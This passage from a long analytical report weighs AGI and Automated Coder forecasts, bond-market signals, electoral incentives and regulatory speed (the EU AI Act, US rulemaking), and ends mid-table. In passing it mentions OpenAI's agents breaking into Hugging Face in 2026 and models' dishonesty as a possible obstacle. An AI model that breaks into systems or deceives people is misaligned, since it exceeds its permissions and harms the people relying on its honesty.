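The earliest dates come from inside the companies. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). A month later another co-founder, Shane Legg, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg means an AI that can do the thinking most people can do, a far lower bar than LEAP's. Both men have a company to promote, but Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by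 2028 in a 2011 interview, long before the present boom.

### Extrapolating from how much AI helps programmers

The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, which it calls the Automated Coder. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up using AI to write code. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a new method for dating it. The simple version has five steps, here with Daniel Kokotajlo's own estimates:

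1. Estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies today. Kokotajlo's figure is 2, so a job that used to take two hours takes one.
2. Subtract one to get the gain. A useless tool leaves speed unchanged at 1, so its gain is 0. Today's gain is 1.
3. Estimate how long the gain takes to double. Kokotajlo says five months.
4. Decide how large the speed-up would be at the milestone. Kokotajlo says 20, a gain of 19.
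5. Count the doublings. Going from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The doubling time in the third step comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to about three and a half months because the newest model in the comparison was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo lengthens it again out of respect for colleagues who think progress is slower. Staff at an AI company probably overrate its tools, but if they overrate them equally each time, the doubling time is still correct. A bigger worry is that the first survey covered thirty of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, who may not resemble the people in the second.

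The table changes one estimate at a time and applies the same arithmetic from mid-August 2026.

| Speed-up today | Doubling time of the gain | Speed-up at the milestone | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
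| 2 | 12 months | 20 | November 2030 |

The figures of 1.04 and 1.2 come from an experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR thinks the experiment understated how much AI helps, because programmers who expected it to be useful were less willing to take part. Even the lowest figure only moves the date to 2030, so anyone who expects the Automated Coder after 2035 has to argue that the doubling of the gain will slow sharply or stop. That is possible, and Brendan Halstead, who worked on the forecast, suggests that the models' poor judgement or dishonesty could become the obstacle, however good they are at coding.

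The project's full model allows the doubling time to change as AI speeds up AI research and as growth in computing power varies. The project also runs the model in two other ways, one extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and the other extrapolating AI companies' revenue. All three methods give similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if independent groups had produced the results, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that they may have leaned subconsciously towards what they already believed.

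Since August the project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Its dates are therefore earlier than a forecast of what will actually happen, by however much the world slows AI down. Only Halstead gives probabilities for the Automated Coder in the text of the August update, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model's probabilities were 70% and nearly 90%, which seemed too confident to Halstead. In the spring, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

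In November the project made its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder and is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given it at most a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

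The change came from METR's study of Anthropic, which took eleven weeks and used internal data and staff interviews, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR combined many tests into a single score for Anthropic's models. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would be making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the fast scenario that the project published in April 2025.

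That conclusion relies heavily on one company and one guess. METR's ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, and the public report leaves out the evidence for ruling out computing power as the cause. The direction is easier to believe, because it fits Amodei's account of the summer.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the field has hardly any resolved forecasts to check its methods against. Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2050, but forecasters have also made many predictions about smaller things, and some of those can now be checked.

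The best-documented trend is the length of task that AI can complete. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised figures from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November, when *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

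In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that AI models would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and thought 40 hours was near the top of the plausible range. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) expected more than 100 hours. In November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, so the January forecast was much too low. The March forecast may prove too high, because at the current rate the horizon would take another five months to reach 100 hours. METR has changed its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

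LEAP's experts expected even slower progress. They also forecast a harder version of the measure, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This length was an hour and a half when the survey opened in April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert also gave even odds that the length would reach eight hours by 2030. If it has grown as quickly as the task length for 50% success, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

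The measure itself has weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking thirty. A rise from three minutes to thirty is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. This makes the early progress look less impressive, but it doesn't undermine the recent progress, which was on longer tasks. Long tasks are scarce, though, and people have often estimated their length instead of timing them. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal adds that models still do worse than people on open-ended work that calls for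 judgement, which includes a lot of professional work.

*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In August 2025, a commenter in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) observed that OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the scenario's steepest curve required four hours by the end of that year. The best model still fell short of four hours in May 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to 75%, and in August 2026 the project's range was 70 to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. They also recorded misses on politics. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges its companies' AI projects, but it had not done so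 by mid-2026.

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panelists estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which mathematicians had solved in 25 years. The experts' median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI. The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it the next day. The newsletter Understanding AI covered the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

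An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise of this kind proves little. Some panelists also gave low numbers because the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, however good AI is at mathematics. But the proof was one of many successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The 2023 researchers had also put a Millennium Prize solution among the few tasks they expected to be more than ten years away. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median forecast of August 2035, from only 18 forecasters. The question may stay open for a while, because it requires an AI working independently and a peer-reviewed paper, and Alpöge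 guided the early part of the work.

Broad panels of experts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, while the best-known fast scenario has overestimated it by a smaller margin. This is a reason to move the panels' dates earlier, but how much earlier is unclear, because a model can pass every test with a checkable answer and still be some way from AGI as LEAP defines it. Apart from the mistaken forecast about the Chinese government, these forecasts cover AI's capabilities rather than its effects on jobs or prices, so institutions preparing for those effects have no comparable track record to consult.

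### What interest rates might reveal

One reason to look for a forecast in market prices is that investors have money at stake. The best-known attempt is *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish. EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. People who expect to be ten times richer in twenty years have little reason to save today and some reason to borrow, and so do people who expect AI to have killed everybody by then. Either belief, if common, should push up long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. At the time, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded only about 1.5%, and the paper concluded that markets were not pricing in transformative AI, good or bad, within thirty years.

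The argument uses a standard economics formula, r = ρ + θg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. A yearly risk of death raises r in the same way as impatience. In a later working paper, the three economists compared many countries and found that long-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth.

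A hypothetical example shows how strong the signal should be. Suppose θ is 1, ordinary growth is 1.5% a year, and transformative AI in ten years would raise growth to 10% for the following twenty years. The thirty-year rate would rise by about 5.7 percentage points if investors were certain of this, by about 1.75 points if they gave it a 50% chance, and by only 0.6 points at 20%. The rise is less than proportional to the probability because a bond is worth most to its owner if AI does not make everybody rich, so that outcome has extra weight in the bond's price.

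The low rates of 2023 were therefore good evidence that investors did not confidently expect explosive growth, but they did little to rule out a one-in-five chance of it. Changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move long-term rates by 0.6 points. The same bonds yielded around 2.5% in 2025, and AI is only one of several possible reasons for the rise.

Some critics think investors haven't considered transformative AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that anybody who knows better could then profit by borrowing at today's rates or betting that they will rise. But the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while money still matters, and it may lose money for years first. Others object that the gains from growth might go mostly to the owners of AI companies. Workers who expect to lose their jobs would then save more, which would push rates down even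 as transformative AI came closer.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields tended to fall around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. The argument predicts that yields would rise if each release brought transformative AI closer. They suggest that investors lowered either their forecasts of growth or their estimates of extreme outcomes, good and bad. Fear for jobs could produce the same pattern. Interest rates are a weak guide to when transformative AI will arrive until these explanations can be separated.

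### The chance of being late, with real forecasts

LEAP's figures can now replace the invented forecast in the calculation of P(T < R), the chance of being late. The quartile years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Multiplying the quartile probabilities by 0.8 gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This moves the even-odds year from 2050 to about 2057.

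The multiplication is approximate, because the people who think AGI most likely probably also expect it soonest. In a panel of two, for example, one member might be certain of AGI before 2100 and give it a 50% chance by 2039, while the other gives it a 60% chance before 2100 and no chance by 2039. Their average chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and their average chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100, is 25%. Multiplying these gives 20%, but their average overall chance of AGI by 2039 is 25%. The LEAP figures are also medians, which don't multiply exactly, and they give dates for a vote by the panel.

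The table counts from December 2026 and spreads the probability evenly between the published dates. For the AI Futures Project, it uses Halstead's August probabilities for the Automated Coder.

| Response time | Response ready by | Late for AGI, LEAP experts | Late for the Automated Coder, Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | End of 2028 | 3% | 39% |
| 5 years | End of 2031 | 8% | 68% |
| 10 years | End of 2036 | 15% | Over 80% |
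| 30 years | End of 2056 | 48% | Over 80% |

The November forecast would raise the first figure in the last column above 50%. The Metaculus forecast falls in between, with about a 35 to 40% chance that a five-year response would come too late for AGI.

The two columns describe different events, and the second matters more to an office that regulates AI laboratories than to an employment ministry. But the definitions explain only part of the gap. Suppose that AGI follows the Automated Coder by two years. An institution that needs five years to prepare for AGI will then be late if the Automated Coder arrives within three. The chance of being late is 58% on Halstead's numbers and 8% on the panel's. Sarma and colleagues likewise concluded that, across the field, people with similar training and the same data often disagree strongly even after they agree on definitions.

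The forecast an institution accepts also affects which improvements are worth making. On the panel's figures, cutting response time from five years to two lowers the risk of being late by only 5 percentage points, while cutting it from thirty years to ten lowers it by 33. On Halstead's figures, the first cut lowers the risk by 29 points, and an institution that goes from thirty years to ten is still almost certain to be late.

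Halstead's column also assumes that nobody slows AI down. If Amodei's 90-day waits applied to six model generations, which is a generous estimate, they would delay everything by about a year and a half. A slowdown this modest would mainly help institutions that are already quick, cutting the two-year institution's risk from 39% to about 10% but the five-year institution's only from 68% to 62%.

In the last row, the more cautious group estimates a 48% chance that AGI arrives within thirty years. Few rules take that long to write, but many loans, power stations and pension promises last thirty years or so, and this is also the chance that AGI arrives while one begun today is still running. So far, this group has tended to predict slower progress than has occurred.

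## Do elections make governments neglect later problems?

Elected governments have a reputation for starting late on problems that are years away. The usual explanation is that voters judge politicians by what they can see on polling day. A minister who tightens the building code annoys builders and house buyers this year, while the earthquake it guards against may come in twenty years, under another minister. If that is right, the minister does better by leaving the code alone.

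Titiunik (2016) compared 70 democracies in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*. In 60 of them, the lower or only chamber of parliament sits for four or five years, so the next parliamentary election is at most five years away.

### Floods and votes

The best-known evidence that voters ignore prevention comes from US disaster spending. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) matches federal disaster spending in the 3,141 US counties to their presidential votes from 1988 to 2004. It compares each county with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between places such as coastal Florida and Nebraska. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters, won the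 president's party no extra votes.

Preparedness was a much better investment than relief. Counties that received 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of preparedness spending saved about $49 million, or $7.37 for each dollar. Including the benefits in later years, with an allowance for interest and wear, raises the saving to about $15 per dollar. The federal government nevertheless favored relief, which won votes. It spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief in the years before the 1988 election, and 5 cents in the years before the 2004 election.

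Healy and Malhotra also looked into why voters reward relief spending but not preparedness spending. Voters didn't simply forget, since relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, but not relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending is nearly all of the shared kind. Voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, even though it was clear which president deserved the credit. This last test is weaker than it looks, because a levee finished in a president's third year still prevents damage mostly in floods that come after the next election.

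The damage itself had no clear effect on the vote. A president could therefore neglect the levees, wait for a flood and win votes with relief payments. A government could likewise neglect the risk of unemployment caused by AI and win votes by compensating people who lose their jobs. The study is a poorer guide to harms that payments can't undo, such as the theft of a dangerous model. Floods are also familiar, and voters know roughly what a levee does, but hardly anyone knows what an AI evaluator does.

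A disaster can make voters value prevention for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their main concern. The difference between the two questions probably explains some of the drop, but not all of it. If public concern fades as quickly after AI incidents, a legislature that needs three years to respond will finish after the public has lost interest.

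### Terms drawn by lot

If short terms cause the neglect, longer terms should reduce it. Countries with long terms differ from countries with short ones in too many ways for a simple comparison to test this, but a few legislatures have assigned their members' term lengths by lottery.

Dal Bó and Rossi (2011), in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, studied two lotteries that set the term lengths of Argentine legislators. When democracy returned in 1983, voters elected all 254 deputies at once, and the chamber drew lots to give half two-year terms and half four-year terms. In 2001, 71 senators drew terms of two, four or six years. According to J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, legislators with longer terms worked harder during their first two years, measured by attendance and by bills introduced and passed. The difference was 0.21 standard deviations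 among deputies and 0.46 among senators. Deputies with four-year terms got nearly twice as many bills approved as those with two-year terms.

Six-year senators outworked four-year senators even when neither group had an election to fight, so campaigning doesn't explain the difference. Term length also had a larger effect on the effort of politicians in competitive seats, who couldn't count on re-election. Dal Bó and Rossi conclude that legislators work harder when they expect to be in office long enough to benefit from the results.

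Titiunik found a similar but less consistent pattern across three American states, where senators draw lots for two-year or four-year terms after each redistricting. In Arkansas, senators with two-year terms introduced 20.6 bills on average, against 30.7 for those with four-year terms. In Texas in 2003, senators with short terms missed 2.9% of votes and the others missed 1.1%. In Illinois, where most senators work full time, there was no real difference on either measure. Senators with short terms didn't vote more in line with the politics of their districts, although with only 31 to 59 senators in each chamber, Titiunik could have missed a modest effect.

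These are proper experiments, which are rare in the study of constitutions, but they measure effort rather than foresight. A senator with a four-year term may file more bills without giving more attention to long-term problems, and none of the measures separated bills that bring benefits in two years from those that take twenty. The lotteries do show that two extra years can change how a politician behaves, so it matters whether an AI milestone falls just inside or just outside a term.

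### Election-year budgets

If politicians win votes at the expense of the future, public budgets should worsen around elections. *Seeing the forest through the trees* (Philips 2016) pooled 1,198 estimates of this effect from 88 studies and found that spending and debt rise and revenues fall. The average partial correlation, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two things move together after controlling for other factors, was 0.05 for spending and −0.11 for the budget balance. Based on the squares of these figures, elections account for a quarter of 1% of the remaining variation in spending and a little over 1% in the balance.

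In *Political Budget Cycles*, Mandon and Cazals (2019) analysed 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little if any systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They found much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report such manipulation.

The problem is bigger in poorer countries. *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies* (de Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu, 2023) found that in 104 such economies the deficit before interest payments rises by 0.6% of GDP around elections and doesn't come back down afterwards. Governments reverse part of the extra spending, but mainly by cutting investment, which leaves later years with both higher deficits and less investment. The pattern is the same in countries that aren't democracies, where elections may be a way to display the regime's strength.

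Budgets record what governments do to please voters but leave out most of what they neglect to do. If a government never writes an AI law, for example, the omission doesn't appear in its accounts. The small effect of elections on budgets is therefore only weak evidence that elections do little harm to long-term policy.

### Impatience or distrust

Perhaps voters would pay for future benefits if they believed they would get them. In 2008 Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews asked Americans about a plan to raise taxes and trim benefits now to prevent a worse shortfall in Social Security, the state pension. Some respondents read that the shortfall was five years away, and others that it was forty. Support was nearly 20% higher in the five-year version (Jacobs and Matthews 2013, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*).

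The delay mattered only to people with little trust in government. Telling respondents that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" also weakened the effect of the delay. In the full paper, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), Jacobs and Matthews found that people doubted the plan would work as promised, or that later politicians would leave the money alone. They found little sign of plain impatience. Another survey experiment, *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, also found only a slight preference for quick results when it offered people policies whose rewards would come only after several elections.

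A pension shortfall is much easier to describe than transformative AI, and both experiments measured opinions rather than votes. Still, distrust is a plausible obstacle for AI policy. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, voters in a January 2026 Fox News poll overwhelmingly thought AI was moving too fast for the government to regulate properly. In an earlier Fox News poll, eight in ten favoured developing AI carefully, but they split almost evenly over whether the industry, the states or Congress should oversee it.

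Jacobs and Matthews found some ways to get around distrust. Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment if the money would go into a trust fund reserved for that purpose. They were also more willing to pay a fuel tax if their local government, rather than Congress, would run the project.

### The forecasts and the electoral calendar

President Trump's term ends in January 2029, as do the terms of the House members elected in November 2026. France elects a president in 2027, and Britain must hold a general election by August 2029. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would be while Trump is in office. Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, which could be before or after the November 2028 US election. The median LEAP expert expects AGI in 2050, after six more US presidential elections.

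The table divides three of the forecasts by presidential term, spreading the probability evenly between the published dates as before.

| Forecast | Before January 2029 | January 2029 to January 2033 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, Halstead in August | 39% | 33% | 28% |
| AGI, Metaculus | 17% | 27% | 56% |
| AGI, LEAP experts | 3% | 6% | 91% |

Suppose a precaution loses a president 10 units of goodwill now but saves 40 if the milestone arrives and goes wrong before the next election. A president who cares only about that election should take the precaution if the chance of that outcome is above 25%. Even if the milestone were certain to go wrong once it arrived, the LEAP and Metaculus figures would put the chance below 25%, though Halstead's would not. Short timelines therefore weaken the usual argument that elections make governments neglect later problems, because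 a self-interested politician who expects the milestone soon has a reason to act.

Short timelines give a politician a reason to act only if the politician believes them and the milestone produces something voters can see. An AI company could have its Automated Coder by the middle of 2028 and few voters would notice before November. They would notice job losses, but those could take years longer. And if the precaution is a law that takes four years to write, its benefit still falls outside the term, however short the timeline is.

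### What happened in 2026

Many Americans already worry about the pace of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of American adults in a poll published on 8 October said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. YouGov (2026) found that majorities in both parties, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans, thought AI was advancing too quickly.

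Public concern about the pace of AI also predates the summer's events. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% held that view in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The questions differ slightly, but the breach doesn't seem to have changed opinion much. Concern about jobs was more common. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from March, seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% in the same poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier.

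AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) adds that eight in ten want the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control. This demand for prevention is unexpected given the flood study, but people can tell a pollster that something is important without giving anything up. Their opinions become firmer, and more local, when they would have to pay. In a Politico poll described by RealClearPolling, 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill. More people named electricity costs as their main concern (29%) than job losses (21%).

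The midterm campaigns responded to concern about electricity bills. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became prominent in major races, while few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reports that on 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in nearly all of them. This resembles the county data on disaster relief, in that voters responded to a cost they could see on a bill. It is weaker evidence of how they weigh AI's other risks, because the measures asked only about data centres.

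Trump's language changed over the same weeks. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). Electoral pressure is one explanation, since 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI and the midterms were close. But the heads of the leading AI companies had also called for a slowdown in September, and Trump cannot run again.

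Politicians in their final term may still care about voters. Titiunik and Feher (2018), in *Legislative behaviour absent re-election incentives*, detected no difference in the output of Arkansas senators who had lost the incentive of re-election, though the chamber has only 35 members. After the midterms, however, Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). Voters' worries may have changed his tone but had not yet led to a change in the law.

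### Which view gains

People who want to slow AI down gain the most, because most voters already think AI is moving too fast and don't have to be persuaded to care about a distant problem. Trump's main objection, that China would get ahead, matters less to the public than to the White House. In the October poll, slightly under half of adults rated competing with China as highly important, while about eight in ten gave human control that rating. Nobody has yet tested how much public support for slowing AI would remain if it had visible costs, such as lost investment or more expensive services.

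The evidence supports John and MacAskill's reforms less than they might expect. Elections seem to discourage prevention, but the survey experiments suggest that the cause is voters' distrust more than their impatience, and voters wouldn't obviously trust a chamber for future generations more than existing ones. Protected funds and simple, checkable promises address distrust more directly.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's effects will take decades, most of those effects will fall outside any current term, and the argument that elections make governments neglect later problems applies in full. This is awkward for their remedy because resilience is largely preparedness, which American voters failed to reward.

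Such neglect would weaken the case for waiting the most, because that case is strongest when the legislature prepares in the meantime. Preparation costs money today for a benefit that voters may never notice, so a government that responds to votes will be tempted to wait without preparing.

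## How fast can governments make binding rules?

A government that starts late can still finish on time if it works quickly. Its response time has four stages. Officials *draft* a rule, a legislature or agency *adopts* it, the rule starts to *apply* to the people it covers, and an authority gains the power to *enforce* it. News coverage tends to stop at adoption, but for parts of the European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law so far, nearly half of the response time comes after adoption.

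### The EU AI Act, date by date

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and a draft law on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use and set strict duties for some, such as software for screening job applicants, but not for others, such as spam filters. This approach works poorly for *general-purpose models*, the kind behind chatbots, because one model can do thousands of tasks and nobody can judge its risks from any one of them.

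Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, writes that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, raised the problem in the public consultation of August 2021. According to the institute's *Historic Timeline*, the French government published a text on general-purpose AI on 13 May 2022, while it was chairing the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. The Council agreed its position that December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added stricter duties for the models in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal on 9 December after three days of talks, according to the Council's *Timeline*. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

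Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT surprised EU legislators. Uuk replies that legislators already knew the Commission's draft lacked rules on general-purpose models, and that ChatGPT made this gap politically impossible to ignore. Uuk helped to shape the provisions on these models and so has a stake in the argument, but the French text does predate ChatGPT by six months. Slow adoption had an advantage here, because if the EU had passed the Commission's draft within a year, the law would have contained nothing on general-purpose models.

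The table divides the process into stages for three sets of rules.

| Stage | General-purpose models | Stand-alone high-risk systems | High-risk AI inside products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, from the white paper to the proposal | 14 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| Adoption, from the proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 39 months | 39 months |
| Wait until the rules apply | 12 months | 40 months | 48 months |
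| Further wait until anyone can enforce them | 12 months | None | None |
| Total | 6 years 5 months | 7 years 9 months | 8 years 5 months |

Adoption was the longest stage for general-purpose models, but for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or built into medical devices, the longest stage is the wait between adoption and application, because the technical standards are unfinished. A company that follows the EU's official standards is legally presumed to comply, and without them it has to guess what a duty such as "accuracy" requires. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service has since updated, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the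 rest are still in development.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, describes how the EU institutions split the AI changes off from a larger package so that the new dates would take effect before the first high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The new dates took effect six days before that deadline. The rules for stand-alone systems were postponed by sixteen months to December 2027, and those for AI inside products by a year to August 2028.

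The EU took eight months to delay duties that it had taken more than three years to adopt. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. The delay is easier to defend than this criticism suggests, because enforcing the rules without standards would have punished companies for guessing wrong about how to comply. But passing the law faster would have done little to speed up the high-risk rules unless the standards bodies had also worked faster.

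The rules for general-purpose models reached companies sooner because the EU used a voluntary code of practice in place of standards. The AI Office, a new body inside the Commission, convened nearly a thousand participants to write the code and published it in July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the rules. Most big developers signed it, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The rules applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, test models, order a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

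Counted from the warnings of August 2021, the response took five years.

### Ordinary rules in the United States

Most binding federal rules in the United States come from agencies, which need authority from Congress to issue them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in a 2009 report and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average.

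Little of this time is legally required. An agency normally gives the public 60 days to comment on a proposal. The White House can take up to 90 days to review the proposal and another 90 to review the final version, and a major rule then cannot take effect for another 60 days. These steps add up to ten months. Agencies spend most of the remaining three years analysing costs, drafting, and answering comments thoroughly enough to survive a lawsuit. Congress has not yet given any agency general authority over advanced AI models, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to agencies that interpret an unclear old law to cover a new problem.

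States can move much faster. Utah's legislature passed an AI law during its 45-day session in early 2024. The governor signed it on 13 March, and it took effect on 1 May, three and a half months after the session opened. The law is narrow. It mainly requires businesses to disclose that a customer is talking to an AI if the customer asks, and licensed professionals such as doctors to disclose this without being asked.

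California's law on the most advanced AI models took effect in January 2026, a year after the bill was introduced. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But its sponsor had introduced a tougher bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed, so the full process took nearly two years.

### What a crisis speeds up

The usual reply to figures like these is that governments move fast when they have to. On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page plan to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. The House of Representatives voted down an expanded version on 29 September, share prices plunged, and President Bush signed a revised law worth $700 billion on 3 October. The CARES Act, a pandemic relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, became law in March 2020, eight days after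 it was introduced in the Senate. Banks were making loans under it a week later.

For each of these times, the table gives the chance that an equally long response started in December 2026 would come too late for AGI, based on the LEAP experts' forecasts used earlier, or for the Automated Coder, based on Halstead's. The times are measured from different starting points because nobody recorded when Utah's legislators first noticed a problem.

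| Process | Time taken | Late for AGI, LEAP experts | Late for the Automated Coder, Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue, from plan to law | 2 weeks | Under 1% | 1% |
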